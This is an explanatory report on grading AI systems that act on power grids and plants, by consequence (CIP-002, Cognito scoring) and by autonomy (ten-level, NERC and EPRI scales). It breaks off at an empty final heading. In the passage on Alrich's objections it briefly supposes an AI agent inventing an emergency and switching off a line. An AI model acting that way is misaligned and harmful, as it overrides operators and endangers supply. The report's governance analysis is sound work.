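# Governing AI that acts on power grids and industrial plants: risk tiers by operational impact and autonomy

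## How grids and plants are controlled, and where AI enters

Electricity networks, power stations and process plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Most OT is conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and can check line by line. Utilities and plant owners are now adding AI to it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

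How much an AI error matters depends on what the system's output can affect. A mistake in a maintenance list may lead to a wasted visit to a substation, while a mistaken command to a circuit breaker can cut off a town's power. Under risk tiering, the operator grades each AI system by how much harm its failure could do and by how far it may act without a person approving each action. Together, the two grades determine how deep a review the system needs. Both are hard to understand without some knowledge of how grids and plants are controlled.

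### One measurement and one command

To measure the current in a transmission line, an instrument transformer in the substation at the end of the line scales hundreds or thousands of amperes down to a signal that electronics can handle. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged computer on the site, reads the signal. The central server of the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls the RTUs for their readings at fixed intervals. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives five seconds and 60 seconds as examples. Most SCADA systems on the grid poll every two to six seconds, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

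The server stores the reading, displays it on the operator's screen in the control room, and raises an alarm if it is outside the permitted range. Commands take the same path in reverse. To take the line out of service, the operator selects its breaker on the screen and confirms. The server sends the command over fibre, radio or a telephone line, the RTU energises the breaker's opening mechanism, and the contacts separate. A few seconds later, the next poll shows that the breaker is open and the current is zero.

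A power station or refinery uses a distributed control system, the equivalent of SCADA for a single site. The operator's command is usually a set point, or target value, such as a steam pressure. A local controller repeatedly compares the measured pressure with the target and moves a valve until the two match. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. The loops can also be nested, so that the output of one becomes the target of another.

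Write authority is permission to send commands or settings to equipment, not only to read data. It covers set points as well as breakers, because software that can change even one set point can move a valve without commanding it directly. The effects can spread beyond the site. NIST describes a case in which the microwave link behind a transmission SCADA system fails, a large generating unit goes offline because it can't be monitored, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a wide blackout that reaches refineries and water works.

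### Protection relays and safety instrumented systems

SCADA is far too slow to respond to a short circuit. When a tree touches a line, current can climb to tens of thousands of amperes and wreck equipment before the next poll. Local protection relays handle these faults instead. A relay measures a quantity such as current or temperature and acts when it passes a preset limit, usually by tripping a breaker. It can also throttle back a generating unit, according to training slides from PJM (2025), a large US grid operator. Once tripped, the breaker must interrupt the fault within a few cycles, according to IEEE's *Power System Protection*. One cycle at 60 hertz lasts about 17 milliseconds, so three cycles take about 50 milliseconds.

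Many faults clear themselves, so relays often reconnect the line after a short delay and disconnect it for good only if the fault is still there, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Backup relays with longer timers act if the first ones fail, but they may take a larger part of the network out of service.

The counterpart in plants that handle dangerous processes is the safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings the plant to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached. It has sensors, a logic unit, and valves or switches. For instance, if pressure in a reaction vessel passes the limit, the logic unit shuts the feed valve, whatever the ordinary controller is doing.

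Designers keep this equipment separate because the ordinary control system can itself fail. A safety system that shared a sensor or a processor with the ordinary controller could fail at the same time and from the same cause. According to NIST, designers historically isolated the safety system physically and logically, with no network connection. Some newer products combine the two systems so that the safety system can pass information to the control system, but the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. Grid relays are similarly independent because they carry their own logic and can act without instructions from the control centre.

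The separation limits how much harm an AI system can do, provided the system cannot alter the relay settings or the safety logic. It protects equipment and people better than it protects supply. If an AI system overloads a line and the relay correctly trips it, the line survives, but the power it carried must reach customers over other lines or they lose supply.

### From milliseconds to days

A grid has to match generation to consumption continuously, because storing electricity in bulk is still expensive. Frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, indicates how closely the two match, and it falls when generation runs short. When a large power station drops out, the heavy turbines still spinning elsewhere first slow the fall by giving up some of their rotational energy. Governors, the speed regulators on the generators, respond within milliseconds to seconds by admitting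 more steam or water. Together these stop the decline within about a minute, but they do not restore the frequency to its earlier level.

A slower loop does that, over roughly one to ten minutes. Its name is automatic generation control, and it works from a number called the area control error (ACE), the amount in megawatts by which one operator's area is out of balance. Software in the control centre recalculates it at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

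ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's duty to help hold the frequency, written as a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. NERC gives the example of an area with a B of −50 that has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing in 310, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second is −5, so the error is −10 − (−5) = −5. The area should be generating 5 megawatts more, and the software signals its generators to increase their output.

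No person approves each of those signals, and no AI produces them. Equipment has acted on computer outputs in this way for decades. People are comfortable with this at least partly because an engineer can redo the calculation on paper, which nobody can do for a neural network with millions of learned parameters.

Dispatch, the choice of which generators run and how much power they produce, happens over minutes to hours. Operators typically schedule by the hour and adjust within it. They also follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important single generator or line without overloading what remains. After such a loss, according to FERC, they generally have no more than 30 minutes to return the system to normal limits. Planning covers the days ahead and beyond. A steam plant may need several hours to start, so demand has to be forecast a day ahead, and maintenance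 crews need even longer notice.

The time available for a control action partly determines how autonomous an AI system must be. A relay trips too quickly for a person to approve it, so an AI system working at that speed would have to act alone or not be used. Human approval becomes practical only when there are minutes or more to decide, as with a recommendation about tomorrow's schedule.

### The Purdue levels

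Engineers commonly describe the layers of an industrial network with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model to list established and potential AI uses at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote this joint guidance with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

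| Level | What is there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, breakers, motors | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1, local controllers | RTUs and programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
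| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production management | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data that has already left the OT network. The level where software runs doesn't reliably indicate what it can affect. For example, a model on the business network can influence a maintenance plan that takes a transformer out of service. Even inside a level 1 controller, a model may only raise a flag.

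AI can also enter grids and plants as part of other products. CISA and its partners point out that some OT devices now have AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to function. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* compares vendors' products in five families of grid software, including SCADA, by whether AI is absent, planned, available through an outside application, or part of the core product. The comparison relies on vendors' claims, which the laboratory has not tested. Even so, a utility could acquire AI through an ordinary software upgrade, and an inventory that lists only deliberate AI purchases would miss it.

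### Three kinds of AI

The joint guidance defines AI broadly enough to include ladder logic (the fixed programming of industrial controllers) and even some safety instrumented systems, although it focuses on machine learning, language models and agents. Operators assessing risk will find it more useful to consider what the software outputs than whether it counts as AI.

Predictive models estimate quantities such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a bearing will fail. They learn from past data and are the most familiar kind of model on the grid. In a fictional example from CISA, a plant owner wants a model that detects generator failures 30 days in advance and aims to cut downtime by a quarter. The risk the owner records is replacing parts too early, which is expensive but not especially dangerous. Predictive models also lose accuracy as equipment, weather or operating practice departs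 from the training data, a problem called drift.

Learned controllers output an action. They are often built with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and gradually settles on a rule for what to do in each state. For a distillation column, the rule might set a valve position directly from temperatures and flows. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a survey from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, covers reinforcement learning among the techniques for power systems and calls for human-machine interfaces good enough for people to check the results and stay engaged. The obvious worry is that a learned controller with write authority will make a bad move in a state that the simulator never produced, whereas a predictive model would only give a bad number.

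A language model answers requests in ordinary language, and an agent built on one can also look up data, choose steps and carry them out through other software. Developers usually build some randomness into the model's answers, so the same question can get different replies. The model can also produce plausible but false statements. Much of the grid work with language models so far does not involve operating equipment. For example, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR, describes using them to keep an inventory of state and local energy ordinances, with real-time operation as an ambition.

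### Three routes from output to equipment

The same model output can reach equipment in different ways. Suppose a model predicts that a line will overload in 20 minutes unless a nearby power station cuts its generation by 50 megawatts.

In an advisory system, the model only makes recommendations. The operator reads them, decides what to do, and enters any change through the ordinary controls, so the AI needs only read access. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes this approach, with machine learning giving operators recommendations in real time. The US Department of Energy is also funding this kind of support under its Genesis Mission, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

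On the second route, the software prepares the new setting and applies it automatically if the operator approves. The protection from this approval step depends on whether the operator has the time and information to reject the setting.

In the third route, the software sends the reduction straight to the power station without a person approving it. Engineers call control "closed loop" whenever measured results feed back into it. Applied to AI, the term means that AI outputs reach equipment without a person approving each one. CISA and its partners make their own distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for changes, and active systems, which influence control directly and where problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise limiting active control without a person in the loop.

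The kind of AI does not determine how its output reaches the equipment, so an operator has to trace where each output goes. A demand forecast seems harmless, but if it flows automatically into the software that dispatches generators, it changes what they do without anyone approving the change. An agent built on a language model may have no connection to the plant, even if it appears to act on its own initiative.

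### Who sets the rules

In the United States, FERC reviews and approves mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system (large generators and high-voltage lines) under a 2005 law. NERC, a non-governmental body certified by FERC, develops and enforces those standards. The law excludes local distribution, where state utility commissions oversee the service and retail rates of investor-owned utilities. Nuclear regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, license reactors and inspect their safety. In the European Union, national regulators oversee the energy networks, and the European Commission and national market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. CISA and its partner agencies issue joint guidance, which is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties.

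## Grading a system by what its failure could do

An AI system's consequence grade rates how much harm its failure could do to people, equipment and supply. To set the grade, the operator assumes the system has failed and works out what would happen next. The operator considers how likely the failure is later, if at all. This order is practical because a utility installing a new kind of model has few failure records from which to estimate a probability, but its engineers know very well what happens when a given breaker opens at the wrong moment.

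North American utilities already grade their control computers this way under CIP-002, a mandatory cyber security standard that does not mention AI. Idaho National Laboratory has published Cognito, a voluntary method specifically for AI. The two methods can give the same system different grades, mainly because CIP-002 is based on how fast a failure would hurt the grid and how large the affected equipment is, while Cognito adds up many kinds of harm.

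### The 15-minute test

Under CIP-002, one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a utility assigns its computer systems one of three ratings. The rating determines how many of the protections in the other CIP standards apply, including staff training, network perimeters and recovery plans.

The bulk electric system (BES) is, roughly, the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations that feed it. NERC's glossary defines a BES Cyber Asset as a programmable device that, if unavailable, degraded or misused, would harm equipment whose loss would affect the reliable operation of the BES. The harm must occur within 15 minutes of the device going wrong or failing to act when needed. Utilities must disregard spare capacity when applying this definition, so a device that can knock out a line qualifies even when a parallel line could carry the load. The utility groups one or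 more of these assets into a BES Cyber System according to the job they do, and rates that system as a whole.

The definition's 15-minute test depends on how quickly a failure could do harm, not on how large the harm would be. AI software that adjusts the voltage at a large substation meets the test because it can push equipment past its limits within seconds. A model that ranks transformers for replacement does not, because a bad ranking takes months to do damage. A day-ahead demand forecast also falls outside the definition, as long as people use it only to plan tomorrow's generation. Yet a bad enough forecast could leave the grid short of power the next evening, which may be worse than a fault at one substation. The size of the harm counts only later, when systems that meet the test are rated.

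A forecast for the next few minutes that feeds directly into dispatch software would meet the definition, because an error in it could move real machines within the 15 minutes.

### High, medium and low ratings

The table gives the main thresholds in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest version of the standard. The generation thresholds are the same in the version now in force.

| Rating | BES Cyber Systems that receive it |
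|---|---|
| High | Those at the control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas of the grid; of balancing authorities that handle at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation in one synchronised grid; and of operators that control the most important lines, substations or power stations |
| Medium | Those associated with power stations of at least 1,500 MW; transmission at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more; well-connected substations between 200 and 499 kV; automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more of customer demand; and many smaller control centres |
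| Low | All others at control centres, substations, power stations and certain facilities for protecting or restarting the grid |

A system gets the higher rating as soon as it meets any one criterion. Some of the criteria need arithmetic. At a power station, for example, medium applies only to systems shared between generating units that could disrupt at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. Take a station with three 600 MW units. An AI controller that can upset one unit puts 600 MW at risk and is low, and so is one shared by two units, at 1,200 MW. If the owner connects the same software to all three, it could disrupt 1,800 MW, and it becomes medium. (The planners of the grid can also designate a plant as critical whatever its size, which would raise the rating.)

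A substation between 200 and 499 kV earns 700 points for each 200 to 299 kV line that connects it to another station, and 1,300 for each 300 to 499 kV line. Its systems are rated medium if the total exceeds 3,000 and the lines reach at least three other stations. A substation with only 230 kV lines needs five of them (3,500 points) to pass the points threshold, because four total 2,800.

These criteria rate the site more than the software. Suppose a medium-rated substation has one AI system that can open every breaker and another that can only adjust a single transformer. If both meet the 15-minute test, both are rated medium. The shared rating is reasonable for cyber security, since an intruder who gets into one system may reach the other. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding which one needs more careful testing.

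CIP-002's coverage also has gaps. For companies that distribute power locally, it covers only a short list of equipment, such as the 300 MW disconnection schemes and certain protection systems. It exempts nuclear plant systems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers under its own cyber security rules. A utility must identify each site that has low-rated systems but doesn't have to list the systems themselves, so an AI tool at a small substation might not appear on any CIP-002 list.

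Low-rated systems are also the most common kind. FERC noted in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) that a coordinated attack on many of them could do far more damage than their individual ratings suggest. It approved new controls on remote users, their login details in transit, and malicious communications. Those controls are aimed at intruders, but many small sites could also fail together because they run the same AI model. A faulty update from the legitimate supplier could reach 50 low-rated substations in one night through a channel that each utility had approved.

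### The version in force and the changes due in 2028

The version in force is CIP-002-5.1a, which FERC approved in December 2016. On 19 March 2026, FERC approved two successors, CIP-002-7 and CIP-002-8. Version 7 is one of 11 standards approved in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and version 8 builds on it. Version 7 retires immediately before version 8 takes effect, so most utilities will go from 5.1a straight to 8.

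That happens on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 for the package, but the correct date is the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026, and that quarter begins in July. Utilities can adopt the package early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first of those dates was in late November 2026.

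The most useful change for grading AI is the new definition of "control center". NERC found that people were confusing control with authority. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) explains that a company that owns transmission lines now has a control center if it can control them at two or more locations through SCADA, whether or not it has the formal authority to do so. The same principle works well for AI. If software has write access to a breaker, its grade should reflect what it could do with that breaker, even if company policy forbids it to use the access.

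Version 8 also has a new points threshold for transmission control centres. In version 5.1a, any control centre that does a transmission operator's job is rated at least medium. From 2028, a centre that meets none of the criteria for high will be medium only if the lines it monitors and controls total more than 6,000 points. Each line of 100 to 199 kV counts for 250 points towards this threshold, and each line below 100 kV counts for 100. Lines of 500 kV and above score zero because a control centre that runs them is already high.

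A centre that controls twenty 115 kV lines and two 230 kV lines has 5,000 + 1,400 = 6,400 points, which is above the 6,000 threshold for a medium rating. If its total is under 12,000, it may leave out one connected group of lines below 300 kV that mainly serves local customers and, outside energy emergencies, exports no more than 75 megawatt-hours in an hour. Leaving out five of the 115 kV lines would reduce the total to 5,150 and the rating to low. NERC tested the threshold on 22 companies with totals above and below 6,000, under a range of power flows. None of their control centres could do enough harm to deserve a medium rating, which suggests that the threshold is, if anything, cautious.

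The rest of the package adapts the standards to virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers that can share hardware or move from one piece of hardware to another. FERC approved revised definitions of BES Cyber Asset and BES Cyber System with the package. Two criteria in version 8 still explicitly use the 15-minute limit, one for power stations and one for large equipment that supports voltage.

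The package also lets utilities claim exceptions without asking for approval first. If a device can't meet a requirement, the utility may substitute an equally effective protection. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, which would describe some equipment with AI built in. FERC accepted the idea but thought the criteria were too vague. It ordered NERC to clarify them, collect reports from utilities that use the exception, and send the commission the totals every year.

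### Whether advice escapes the test

All of this applies to AI that can act on the grid. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about grid security since 2013, argues that the CIP standards don't cover AI that only advises people. He wrote this in February 2026 in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, after watching grid security specialists discuss how to expand the standards to allow AI in systems that run the grid.

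Alrich is strongly against letting AI agents control those systems. He argues that people accept a risky technology when they can assess the risk beforehand and trust the supplier to fix serious faults, and he thinks large language models meet neither condition. Nobody can read through a trained model to find out what it will do in an emergency, and a supplier that blocks a particular bad behaviour can't be sure it won't return in a slightly different form. He therefore opposes rewriting CIP-004, the standard on personnel, to let an AI agent qualify for access as if it were an employee who had passed a background check.

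Alrich's demand for 100% certainty that an agent would never invent an emergency and switch off a line is too strict. No relay or human operator meets that standard, and grid operators follow the N-1 rule because equipment fails. His point about auditing is stronger, because an engineer can trace a relay's mistaken trip to a setting and correct it, and no comparable procedure exists for a language model.

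He then argues that none of this prevents the industry from using AI for advice. If someone with authorised access to BES Cyber Systems follows a language model's advice, the model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, so the CIP requirements don't apply to it.

In a hypothetical case, a control-room model processes incoming alarms at 14:00, wrongly identifies a line as overheating, and recommends opening a breaker. The operator glances at the screen, agrees, and opens the breaker at 14:04. Power shifts to a neighbouring line, which overloads, and a relay trips it at 14:06, six minutes after the bad advice. This arrangement is plausible, given that ERCOT's operators receive real-time recommendations.

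Timing therefore can't support the argument, which has to rest instead on the claim that the operator's decision is the real cause of the outage. That claim has some merit. The operator is trained, can refuse the advice, and would normally check it against other instruments. Also, if everything an operator might consult were a BES Cyber Asset, the category would include weather websites.

But NERC's definition has no exception for harm that results from a person's actions. Alrich himself says the CIP standards cover systems that directly monitor or control the grid. A monitoring screen doesn't open breakers, but a false reading on it does harm when an operator believes it. If the screen is covered, it's hard to see why a model that interprets the same alarms for the same operator would not be.

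How far the operator relies on the model probably matters most. An occasional second opinion is easy to exclude from the 15-minute test, because the operator would have managed without it. But if the control room's written procedure includes consulting the model before switching, or the utility has removed the old alarm list because the model's summary is better, the model's failure could lead to a wrong action, or to no action, within minutes. Alrich's conclusion holds for advice about slow matters and for advice that people can easily do without. For a model that has become part of real-time operation, a careful utility would treat the test as met, or ask its regional enforcement body before relying on the exemption.

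According to FERC's Order No. 918, NERC told FERC that its CIP Roadmap, published in January 2026, would evaluate the standards against emerging risks, including AI and cloud services. NERC expects to use the results to decide whether it needs further studies, guidance or new standards. Industry associations told FERC that they are also working on AI.

### Cognito's four tiers

CIP-002 is of little use for AI outside the bulk grid, or for harm that takes more than 15 minutes to occur. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) covers more of both. It catalogues AI uses in electricity transmission and distribution, and sorts them into four tiers by what happens if the system fails, gives wrong outputs or gets worse over time.

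| Tier | What a failure could do | Example from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reduce efficiency or miss savings | Predictive maintenance. Engineers review the plans over weeks or months, and routine maintenance continues anyway |
| Moderate | Cause a noticeable problem with limited direct threat to safety or reliability | Forecasts of demand and generation. Errors mostly cost money, and people have hours to correct them |
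| High | Extend outages, damage equipment or endanger people | Wildfire detection. A missed fire can kill, and a false alarm can lead to a large precautionary shutdown |
| Highest | Create immediate danger, with possible cascading outages | Autonomous changes to protection settings, made within milliseconds to seconds |

The catalogue is quick to use, and most utilities will find something in it close to what they are planning. It also rates each technology's maturity separately, so a widely available product can still be in the High tier.

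Its tiers reflect autonomy as well as consequence. Predictive maintenance is Low partly because people make the decisions, and protection settings are Highest partly because nobody has time to intervene. If an operator uses the tier as the consequence grade and then adds a separate autonomy grade, autonomy counts twice. It is cleaner to grade consequence as if the bad output had already reached the equipment, and to account for the chance of a person stopping it in the autonomy grade.

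The mixture also produces some odd results. One Highest entry, for fully autonomous control, includes language models that recommend actions to control-room operators during complex events. The reasons given for the rating all concern automation without human approval, so they don't apply to recommendations. Alrich, by contrast, would leave much the same kind of system outside the mandatory standards.

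Demand response, in which AI controls customers' smart devices to reduce peaks in consumption, is rated only Moderate. Software that dispatches batteries, solar panels, car chargers and flexible loads on the local network is rated High. Some products do both, so a utility that looked them up by name could pick whichever entry was more convenient.

### Scoring an AI that dispatches batteries

After choosing a use from the catalogue, the utility scores its own planned system on the nine categories of harm listed by Jones and colleagues. Each category gets a score from 0 to 5, where 0 means no impact, 1 a minimal impact with quick recovery, 3 a moderate impact that needs a significant response, and 5 serious implications. Scores of 2 and 4 cover impacts in between. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium, and 31 to 45 is high.

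Suppose a utility wants an AI system to charge and discharge batteries on its distribution feeders, the local lines that carry power from substations to homes and businesses. Such a system would usually fall outside CIP-002, because the standard covers only a short list of distribution equipment. If a faulty sensor reading led the software to charge all the batteries at peak evening demand, several feeders would overload and their protective equipment would disconnect them. The scores below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably change several of them by a point.

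| Category | Score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Service or load loss | 4 | Several feeders lose power at the evening peak |
| Outage duration | 3 | Crews need some hours to inspect and reconnect |
| Safety | 3 | Traffic signals and home medical equipment lose supply |
| OT asset integrity | 3 | Some transformers and batteries need repair |
| Privacy and data protection | 1 | The software holds little customer information |
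| Critical data loss | 1 | The utility can restore its operating records from copies |
| Economic cost | 3 | Repairs, compensation and replacement power |
| Reliability metrics | 4 | A visible rise in the year's outage figures |
| Reputation and customer satisfaction | 3 | Local press coverage and complaints |
| **Total** | **25** | **Medium** |

The catalogue, though, puts this kind of system in the High tier because wrong dispatch can disturb voltage and errors can spread across several feeders. The scoring sheet has a line for the catalogue's rating but no rule for what to do when the two ratings differ.

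Some disagreement between the catalogue and the later assessment is to be expected. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the web version of Cognito, presents the catalogue as rating an application's inherent risk and the assessment as rating the organisation's own risk, so a utility with six small batteries could properly score below the catalogue's rating. The scales also differ, since high is the third of four tiers in the catalogue but the top of three bands in the assessment's scoring.

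The rest of the gap comes from adding up the category scores. A system that operates equipment and holds little data will score close to zero for privacy and data loss. The battery system scores 1 in each, so it needs 29 of the 35 possible points in the other seven categories to reach the high band. It gets 23. It would need six more points, and so a much worse accident, to get the label that the catalogue gives it from the start.

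The categories also overlap. The reliability metrics are standard industry averages of how often customers lose power and for how long, so they largely repeat the scores for lost service and outage duration. In the example, those three categories contribute 11 of the 25 points, all for the same outage, while an injury counts in only one category.

### A sum or the worst category

Adding up scores lets many small harms outweigh one very large harm. Suppose a power station installs a learned controller on a boiler, and a failure bursts a pipe, kills a worker and destroys the boiler. The grid has enough spare generation that no customer notices. The owner scores safety 5, equipment 5, cost 3, reputation 2 and everything else zero, for a low total of 15.

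The label matters because Cognito requires its deeper analysis, in which the utility works through failure modes and safeguards, only for medium and high scores. The boiler controller would skip it. A system that scored 2 in eight categories, with nothing worse than a nuisance in any of them, would total 16 and have to go through the analysis. A system with the worst possible score in three categories, such as safety, equipment and lost service, and zero in the others would total only 15 and skip it.

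The catalogue provides some protection here, because Jones and colleagues recommend careful analysis and validation for anything in its top two tiers. But it covers transmission and distribution, so the owner of a boiler or a chemical reactor may find no matching entry and have only the total to go by.

An alternative is to grade a system by its worst category. The table compares the two rules, assuming that a worst score of 0 or 1 means low, 2 or 3 means medium, and 4 or 5 means high. The last row is an AI search tool for maintenance records. It might leak confidential files, a failure scored at 4 for privacy, 3 for reputation, and 1 each for data loss and cost.

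| System | Total | Grade by total | Worst score | Grade by worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery dispatcher | 25 | Medium | 4 | High |
| Boiler controller | 15 | Low | 5 | High |
| Eight nuisances | 16 | Medium | 2 | Medium |
| Records search tool | 9 | Low | 4 | High |

The worst-category rule corrects the boiler controller's grade and brings the battery dispatcher's into line with the catalogue. CIP-002 already works in much the same way. It adds points only within a single criterion, such as a substation's lines, and a system that meets one high criterion stays high however harmless it is otherwise. Engineers who design safety instrumented systems also set a safety integrity level for each safety function separately, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

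The last row shows the rule's own drawback. A leak of maintenance files is a real problem, but it is one for the privacy team, and few people would want it to get the same engineering review as a boiler. If one high score in any category is enough, a large share of a utility's AI systems may end up in the top grade, leaving reviewers less time for the systems that can hurt someone. The rule also gives a system with a single 4 the same grade as one with a 4 in every category.

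A reasonable compromise is to let the worst category set a minimum grade only where the harm is physical, meaning safety, equipment, lost service and outage duration. The total can still raise the grade above that minimum and help decide which of two systems graded high to review first. This way, the boiler controller and the battery dispatcher are graded high, and the search tool stays low.

This means a single score can decide a system's tier. The battery dispatcher is rated high because someone gave lost service a 4, and a hurried project team might convince itself that the score should be 3. Cognito's wording allows this because the difference between a "noticeable" and a "serious" impact is a matter of opinion. CIP-002 leaves less room for interpretation because its thresholds are in megawatts and kilovolts. A utility can do something similar by defining a 4, before anyone proposes a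 system, as a specific number of customers losing power for a specific number of hours.

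## Grading a system by how far it may act alone

The consequence grade measures the harm a bad output would do once it reached the equipment. The autonomy grade measures how far the system may act alone, and therefore how much chance anyone has to stop a mistake before it gets there.

The grid industry's own scales are short and recent. In November 2024, NERC distinguished three modes of AI: decision support, co-pilot and active control. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the electricity industry, is developing a scale with four levels. Both look like condensed versions of a much older ten-level list, first developed for undersea robots. That list still shows most clearly where a person loses the final say.

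### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, where a person supervises a machine that can do some of the work itself. They described ten ways to divide decisions between the person and the computer. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the list for automation in general. The list, paraphrased, is as follows.

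| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Deciding whether to follow it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
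| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | A limited chance to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects to | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

The software first needs write authority at level 5, where it sends the command itself once the operator approves.

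At level 6, a proposed action goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time, whereas level 5 requires the operator's approval. Suppose the software proposes cutting a power station's output by 50 megawatts while the operator is on the phone to a repair crew. At level 5, the cut waits until the operator returns to the screen and approves it. At level 6, with a 60-second countdown, it goes ahead during the call. The two versions could look almost identical to the operator, and a utility might move from one to the other by changing a single setting.

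From level 7 upwards, the software acts alone, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about its actions. In a control room that difference is fairly small because SCADA will show an open breaker regardless of what opened it, though it may not show which program sent the command or why.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An alarm assistant might be highly automated in the first two stages, filtering thousands of alarms with nobody checking, but leave all the switching to the operator. If it hides an important alarm, the operator may not know there is a decision to make. A utility that grades only the final stage will call this tool advisory and overlook the unsupervised filtering.

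In the 2000 model, the primary criteria for evaluating automation are its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of errors are secondary. Risk tiering starts from the consequences of errors, so a utility that uses it must assess the effects on people separately.

Some human-factors researchers doubt that such models predict much. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems of people who design real control rooms.

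For this reason, a level is better read as a description of what the software is permitted to do than as a forecast of how it will behave. An engineer can check the configuration to see whether the software can send a command without approval. The configuration doesn't show whether anyone reads a proposal before approving it, and if an operator approves by habit, a level 5 system works much like one at level 7.

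### NERC's three modes and EPRI's four levels

EPRI's *SAFERai* project aims to give utilities a common way to assess AI before they deploy it. Its four levels are advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. The project's public outline doesn't define these levels. Guidance on autonomy is due in the first six months of a two-year roadmap, version 1.0 of the framework between months 13 and 18, and the full set of tools in 2028.

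Going by the names, the scales line up roughly like this.

| How an action happens | Ten levels | NERC | EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides and enters the command | 2 to 4 | Decision support | Advisory |
| Software sends the command after a person approves | 5 | Co-pilot | Supervised action |
| Software acts within set limits, and a person can step in | 7 to 9 | Active control | Guarded autonomy |
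| Software acts with little or no chance for a person to step in | 10 | Active control | Exceptional autonomous use |

Level 6 is missing from the table because neither set of names makes clear where it belongs. A supplier could reasonably describe acting after a countdown as supervised, since a person can stop it. It is safer to class a system as autonomous if it acts when nobody responds, because the times when an operator is too busy to respond are also when the grid is in trouble.

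EPRI's extra level is useful because a scale with only three modes puts a learned controller that moves one valve in the same class as software that may switch any line in a region. The word "exceptional" also implies that a utility would have to justify each use of that kind, although the definitions may turn out not to require this.

"Co-pilot" is the least helpful of the names because software companies use it for chatbots that only draft text or find documents. PJM, for instance, tested a chatbot built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio that searches PJM's manuals and market rules. Despite the brand name, it is an advisory system.

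A product can't be graded from its name or brochure alone, because the utility decides how to connect it. EPRI therefore plans to collect evidence from the provider about the product and from the deployer about local permissions, connections, training and procedures. AI platform companies and large cloud firms can join utilities as paying founding members that help shape the framework, so some may help define levels for their own products. EPRI says that paying a larger fee doesn't give a member more influence.

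### What a single number hides

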